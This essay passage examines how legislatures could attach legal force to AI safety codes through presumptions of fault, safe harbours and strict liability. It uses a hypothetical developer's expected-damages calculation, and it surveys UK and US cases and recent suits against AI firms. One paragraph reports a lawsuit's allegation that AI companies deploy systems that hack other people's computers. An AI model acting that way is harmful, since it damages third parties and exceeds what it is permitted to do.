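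The amendment addresses this by letting a regulator rebut the presumption. Adherence to the EU code is likewise not conclusive, and section 17 of the 1974 Act gives no formal immunity to an employer that follows an approved code. A legislature can therefore make departure from a code count heavily against a company without promising it protection for following the code.

Rebutting a presumption, though, takes expertise and access to the model. Narayan told Parliament that the AI Security Institute was evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but also that the government had been working with the companies and Washington to keep that access. A regulator that depended on a developer's cooperation could struggle to prove that the developer's compliance with the code had not been enough.

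The code's wording matters as much as its legal status. If the code recommended outside testing only "where appropriate", a prosecutor relying on section 17 would have to prove that testing was appropriate before the court could presume anything.

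## Tying a code to liability

A regulator can fine Larkfield for skipping the outside test, but a person injured by its model will want compensation. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers, publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability no regulation no caselaw no problem for English law*, the taskforce expects contracts to settle most questions of AI liability and negligence to provide the main framework for the rest. Negligence matters more here because safety codes mostly deal with disasters that would hurt people who have no contract with the developer.

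### Codes and the standard of care

In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held two tugs liable after two of the coal barges they were towing sank in a gale off the American east coast in March 1928. Other tugs had heard a storm warning by radio and taken shelter, but these two had no working radios. Their owner pointed out that tug companies did not generally supply radios. Hand accepted that common practice is usually a good guide to what is reasonable, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts must ultimately decide what is required.

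On the same reasoning, Larkfield could not defend itself by showing that its rivals skip outside testing too. A code would help the claimant as evidence that informed people had recommended the precaution before the accident. But a judge would not have to treat the code as the measure of reasonable care. Larkfield could argue that the recommendation was premature, and the claimant could argue that the code was too weak. The value of some AI tests is also much less obvious than the value of a radio was to a tug captain.

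Besides proving carelessness, a claimant must show that the loss would not have happened "but for" the negligence, as the law firm Stevens & Bolton explains. Hand could compare the lost barges with the tugs that heard the forecast and sheltered. Larkfield's victim would have to show that outside testers would have found the fault, and that Larkfield would then have fixed it or held the model back. Because nobody ran the test, there may be little evidence either way.

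### When breaking a rule is negligence in itself

American claimants can prove negligence more easily if the defendant broke a specific safety law. In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), a man was driving a buggy at night without the lights that New York law required when he died in a collision with a car. His widow sued the car's driver, but the state's highest court held that her husband's failure to use lights was itself negligence.

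Many states treat breaking a law as negligence in itself, a rule known as negligence per se, if the law aimed to prevent the kind of accident that happened and to protect people like the victim. In California, the breach creates a rebuttable presumption of negligence, and some other states treat it only as evidence of negligence.

A bare duty to consider a code rarely fits the rule, because it sets no standard of conduct. A jury could decide whether a buggy had lights, but Larkfield's duty was only to think about a recommendation. Its managers did that, so they broke no law when they released the model untested. If they had never opened the code, they would have breached the duty, but the victim would have had as much trouble proving causation as California's Attorney General would have had under SB 1047.

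A developer's own safety framework might fit better. SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their frameworks, so a promise in one to commission outside testing before every release is a definite rule. However, a judge might hesitate to treat a company's own promise as a standard set by the legislature.

### Proof of what the managers knew

The duty could matter more because of the record it produces. Larkfield's page proves that the managers knew of the recommended test, so they could not later claim that nobody at the company had thought of it.

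Juries can impose large punitive damages on a company that had this kind of knowledge. In 1972 a Ford Pinto stalled on a Californian motorway and caught fire when another car hit it from behind, killing the driver and badly burning her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $3.5 million. A Californian appeals court upheld the reduced award in 1981, citing evidence that Ford's managers knew from crash tests that the fuel tank was vulnerable and that cheap improvements were available.

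Larkfield's page is less damning than Ford's crash tests, because Ford had found a defect, whereas Larkfield's managers knew only that experts had advised them to look for one. The page would help show that the danger was foreseeable, but it might not justify punitive damages.

*Catastrophic Liability* argues from case studies in nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity that good documentation reduces the legal exposure of responsible developers. This is plausible when a developer's file contains thorough test results, but less plausible for Larkfield because its file contains a rival's launch date.

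A legislature that wants to constrain developers more tightly can tie the code directly to liability. *AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, compares liability for harm (the stick), immunity in exchange for measures such as audits (the carrot) and no-fault compensation (the net). Under this classification, a safe harbour is a carrot, and presumptions of fault and strict liability are sticks of differing severity.

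### Safe harbours

Ohio passed a safe harbour law for cybersecurity in 2018. If hackers steal personal data and the victims sue for inadequate security, a company can defend itself by proving that it had a written security programme that reasonably conformed to a recognised framework, such as those of NIST or the ISO 27000 series. To keep this defence, the company must keep up with new editions of the framework. The law does not require companies to adopt a framework, and the defence does not cover claims for breach of contract.

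Texas included a narrower protection in an AI law that took effect in January 2026. The law prohibits a short list of intentional abuses, such as developing a system to encourage self-harm, and the state's Attorney General enforces it. A company has a defence if it discovers a violation either through its own testing or through internal review while substantially complying with NIST's risk framework for generative AI or a similar framework. This gives companies a reason to look for problems, which they may avoid doing if every discovery can be used against them. But NIST wrote its framework as voluntary guidance that organisations adapt to their own circumstances, so a company and the Attorney General could easily disagree about what substantial compliance means.

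In California, Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 went further in its original form. The Attorney General would have licensed private organisations to certify AI models, and a developer with a certificate would have had a defence against claims for injury or property damage. The bill did not pass in 2025.

A safe harbour gives developers certainty. A developer that doesn't know what a jury will consider reasonable may spend too little on safety or spend money on the wrong things, and a clear standard gives its engineers a target. ARI also notes that immunity should in principle encourage companies to be open about their practices. Participants in a discussion summarised in RAND's *Tort Liability and Governance for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) included safe harbours among six tools for governing AI.

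The main danger of a safe harbour is that it could protect a company that follows a weak code. In 1928, it could have protected the tug owner if the industry's standard had not mentioned radios. Larkfield could likewise run the one cheap test that a poor code recommended, ignore a danger its own engineers had found, and owe its victims nothing. A legislature could reduce this risk by denying protection to a company that knew of a serious danger.

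Developers would also have a strong reason to influence the code, because every requirement they removed would make immunity easier to obtain. They employ many of the people who understand the technology, so the drafters would almost certainly have to consult them. Under a scheme like SB 813, developers could choose their certifier, and a strict certifier might lose customers to a lenient one.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for rules to stop companies shopping for favourable auditors, and for a body to oversee the auditors. It also describes four levels of assurance an audit could provide. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and neither of the top two levels is feasible yet. A legislature that tied immunity to audits today would therefore rely partly on what developers chose to tell their auditors.

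Brundage and colleagues recommend safe harbours for people who carry out safety research and audits in good faith. These would help outsiders find faults without excusing the developer from paying for the harm those faults cause.

### Presuming fault after an unexplained departure

A presumption of fault works the other way round. A statute could require courts to presume that a developer was negligent if it departed from the code without first giving an adequate safety reason. Larkfield could still escape liability, but it would have to prove that it had taken proper care in some other way.

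The European Commission proposed a related rule in its AI Liability Directive in 2022. If a company defied a court order to disclose evidence about a high-risk AI system, the court would have presumed that the company had breached its duty of care, unless it proved otherwise. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The EU's new Product Liability Directive contains some similar presumptions, but about defects and causation rather than fault.

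This design suits AI because the developer knows what it tested and the victim does not. It also lets a developer use a more reliable test than the code's and explain why. A weak code does less damage than it would under a safe harbour, because following it gives a company no immunity.

However, an ambitious code could do more damage, because cautious developers would run even a useless test to avoid the presumption. Large companies might even welcome expensive recommendations that smaller rivals could not afford, and press the code's writers to include them. Courts would also have to decide which explanations were adequate, and developers might write long documents full of standard reasons, as listed companies have under comply-or-explain rules.

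If the law presumes only fault, the victim must still prove causation. Larkfield could admit it was careless and still win because nobody could show what the missing test would have found. A legislature that wanted victims to win more often would need to extend the presumption to causation, at least for the kinds of harm the recommended test was designed to detect.

### Strict liability

Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm its model causes even if the developer was careful. English law imposes very little strict liability for AI. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* reports the taskforce's view that strict product liability typically applies only to AI built into a physical product. Someone injured by a robot might therefore have a strict liability claim, but someone injured through a model that Larkfield offers online probably would not.

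Britain already applies strict liability to another dangerous technology. Under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, the operator of a nuclear site must pay for injury or property damage from an accident even if nobody proves it was at fault. The Act also caps the operator's liability and requires the operator to arrange insurance or other funds to cover claims. A Rhode Island bill introduced in 2025 would have imposed strict liability on AI developers for some injuries to people who were not using the model.

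The Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) argues that liability automatically scales with risk and leaves the choice of precautions to companies, which are often best placed to find cheap ones. It accepts that developers and their customers should be largely free to divide liability by contract, but not liability for harm to third parties, who had no chance to negotiate. If strict liability worked perfectly, the code would need no legal force, because a developer would follow it wherever doing so reduced expected damages by more than it cost.

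The same rule would also make a careful developer pay for accidents that nobody could have prevented. It might discourage a small company from releasing a useful model, particularly one that users can modify in ways the company cannot control. Parties could still dispute causation under strict liability. If a criminal used Larkfield's model and two others to plan an attack, a court would have to decide how much each model had contributed.

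The most serious difficulty is that a company can pay only what it has. If an accident would bankrupt Larkfield several times over, its shareholders would lose no more than in one that only just bankrupted it, so the threat of damages gives them no reason to guard against the extra harm. Insurance helps only if insurers will sell it. In a lawsuit against developers, Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other plaintiffs quote a November 2026 stock-market filing in which Anthropic warned investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident.

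Brundage and colleagues urge governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests to exclude AI risks, and to insist on explicit cover for those risks when they buy from frontier developers. Compulsory insurance would at least give insurers a reason to inspect a developer's precautions. A public compensation fund, ARI's "net", could pay victims without a trial. But if every developer paid the same levy, none would save money by being more careful.

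### What would make Larkfield wait?

A calculation with invented numbers shows how these rules affect Larkfield's decision. Assume that:

- waiting a month for outside testing costs Larkfield £50 million;
- the model has a 5 per cent chance of causing serious harm if Larkfield skips the test, and a 2 per cent chance if it runs the test and fixes what the testers find;
- the harm would amount to £2 billion, and Larkfield could pay it all.

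Expected damages are the chance of harm times the chance that the victims win in court times £2 billion. Assume that, under a bare duty to consider, the victims would have a 20 per cent chance of winning if Larkfield had skipped the test and 10 per cent if it had run it. These figures reflect ordinary negligence law, because Larkfield has considered the code and so faces no penalty under the duty itself.

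A presumption covering both fault and causation raises the victims' chance of winning to 70 per cent if Larkfield skipped the test. A safe harbour reduces it to zero if Larkfield ran the test. Under strict liability, the chance is 90 per cent whether or not Larkfield ran the test. The other 10 per cent is the risk that the victims fail to prove that the model caused the harm.

| Rule | Expected damages if Larkfield skips the test | Expected damages if it runs the test | Saving from testing | Does it wait? |
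|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare duty to consider | £20m | £4m | £16m | No |
| Safe harbour | £20m | £0 | £20m | No |
| Presumption of fault | £70m | £4m | £66m | Yes |
| Strict liability | £90m | £36m | £54m | Yes, narrowly |

Testing is worthwhile on these figures because it costs £50 million and reduces the chance of a £2 billion loss by three percentage points, which is worth £60 million. Hand later suggested, in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), that a precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the expected loss it prevents. By that measure Larkfield would be negligent if it skipped the test, but under a bare duty it would expect to save money by skipping it, because its victims would usually lose in court.

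The safe harbour is worth only £4 million more to Larkfield than the bare duty, because immunity has little value to a company that does not expect to pay much anyway. If a legislature combined the safe harbour with the presumption, the saving from testing would rise to £70 million, but nearly all of that would come from the presumption.

This result depends on the victims' chance of winning if Larkfield skips the test. A 5 per cent chance of a £2 billion loss is an expected loss of £100 million, so each extra percentage point in their chance of winning adds £1 million to Larkfield's expected damages. With the other figures unchanged, Larkfield waits only if that chance is above 54 per cent. A presumption that companies could easily rebut in court might raise it from 20 to 40 per cent, which would not change Larkfield's decision. Under a bare duty, the one-page record might raise it to 30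 per cent, which would also be too low.

The rules that worked would stop working if Larkfield could pay only £1 billion. The saving from testing would fall to £33 million under the presumption and £27 million under strict liability, so the company would skip the test under all four rules. In a catastrophe, the gap between the harm and the company's assets could be far larger.

Suppose instead that the test is poor and reduces the chance of harm only from 5 to 4 per cent. It is then not worth running, because it costs £50 million and prevents an expected loss of only £20 million. Under strict liability, running it would save Larkfield only £18 million, so the company would rightly skip it. Under the presumption, running it would still save £62 million, so Larkfield would run a poor test to protect itself in court. A presumption of fault therefore depends on the quality of the code, while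 strict liability depends on the developer's ability to judge its own risks.

Nobody knows the real probabilities for a frontier model. Managers confident in their product might put the chance of harm at 1 per cent, and then none of these rules would make them wait.

### Liability proposals in Britain and California

Two parliamentary committees criticised Britain's liability rules in 2026. In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that large technology companies had "far too much freedom" to pass liability to the organisations that deploy their systems. A hospital that buys a diagnostic tool built on Larkfield's model might have to accept a contract that leaves it with the losses, even though only Larkfield can change the model. The committee thought responsibility for preventing harm should rest with whoever can best prevent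 it.

According to Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, the committee wanted everyone in the supply chain of a high-risk system to have due diligence duties that varied with their role and the seriousness of the risk. The statute would set out broad principles, and codes of practice would supply the detail. A code would then be tied to a separate legal duty, which a bare duty to consider the code does not provide. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the government's deadline to respond passed without any commitments.

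The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee included "inadequate liability and redress mechanisms" among the ten gaps it listed in November. It also suggested a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm. An absolute duty would resemble strict liability, whereas a duty to take only reasonable steps would require courts to decide what was reasonable, with a safety code as an obvious starting point.

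California has moved away from liability in its frontier AI legislation. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care, but liability provisions were traded away in its successor, SB 53, after the technology industry lobbied, as Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. Claimants in California have had to rely on older laws.

### The nonprofits' lawsuit

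Four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco on 12 November 2026. They want a court order that would stop the companies from developing or deploying more capable systems and stop AI systems from directing research into such systems, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026).

The plaintiffs rely heavily on the companies' own warnings. Their complaint quotes Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, saying in 2015 that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, putting the chance of things going "really, really badly" at about 25 per cent. It also cites warnings from Elon Musk of SpaceX and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, and a Google DeepMind paper on severe harms.

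These statements make it hard for the companies to argue that nobody could have foreseen a catastrophe. They are weaker evidence that any particular decision was careless. Altman was speaking years before any of the models in the case existed, and a person can believe a technology is dangerous while taking great care with it. Larkfield's one page, which links named managers to one model and one missing test, would be more useful to a claimant than any of these quotations. A court that gave such warnings too much weight might also discourage executives from making them.

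The plaintiffs allege breaches of California's Unfair Competition Law rather than seeking compensation for an accident. Under that law, private plaintiffs can obtain an injunction or the return of money, but not damages. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful, including developing superintelligence and deploying systems that hack other people's computers. Hacking is already a crime, although a court would have to decide whether a developer is responsible for what its agents do. No California statute prohibits developing superintelligence, so that claim depends on the plaintiffs' broader argument that the companies are creating a public nuisance.

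The advocacy groups must also show that they themselves have lost money or property. ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports their claim that they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so this part of the case is stronger than it may look.

A safety code with legal force might have allowed the plaintiffs to ask for a more modest order, such as one requiring the companies to complete a specific test before the next release. A judge may be reluctant to halt a whole industry's research, and would have trouble defining a "more capable" system. An order to complete a test would be much easier to write and enforce. But if the companies had a duty only to consider the code, the judge could only order them to read it.

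Florida's Attorney General brought a separate case against OpenAI in June, alleging that the company pursued growth "despite knowing the danger of ChatGPT", as the Attorney General's Office put it. EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* lists breach of a duty of care and public nuisance among the claims. In September, the state asked the court to bar OpenAI from any further model development without outside oversight. Bot Mutiny, citing Reuters, reports that an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had paused training its most capable models after that request, until it had more safeguards in place. The judge had not ruled by mid-November. If the lawsuit caused the pause, the prospect of a court order changed OpenAI's conduct more than any duty to consider safety codes is known to have done. But OpenAI was also dealing with the aftermath of the Hugging Face attack and California's investigation,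 and either could explain the pause.
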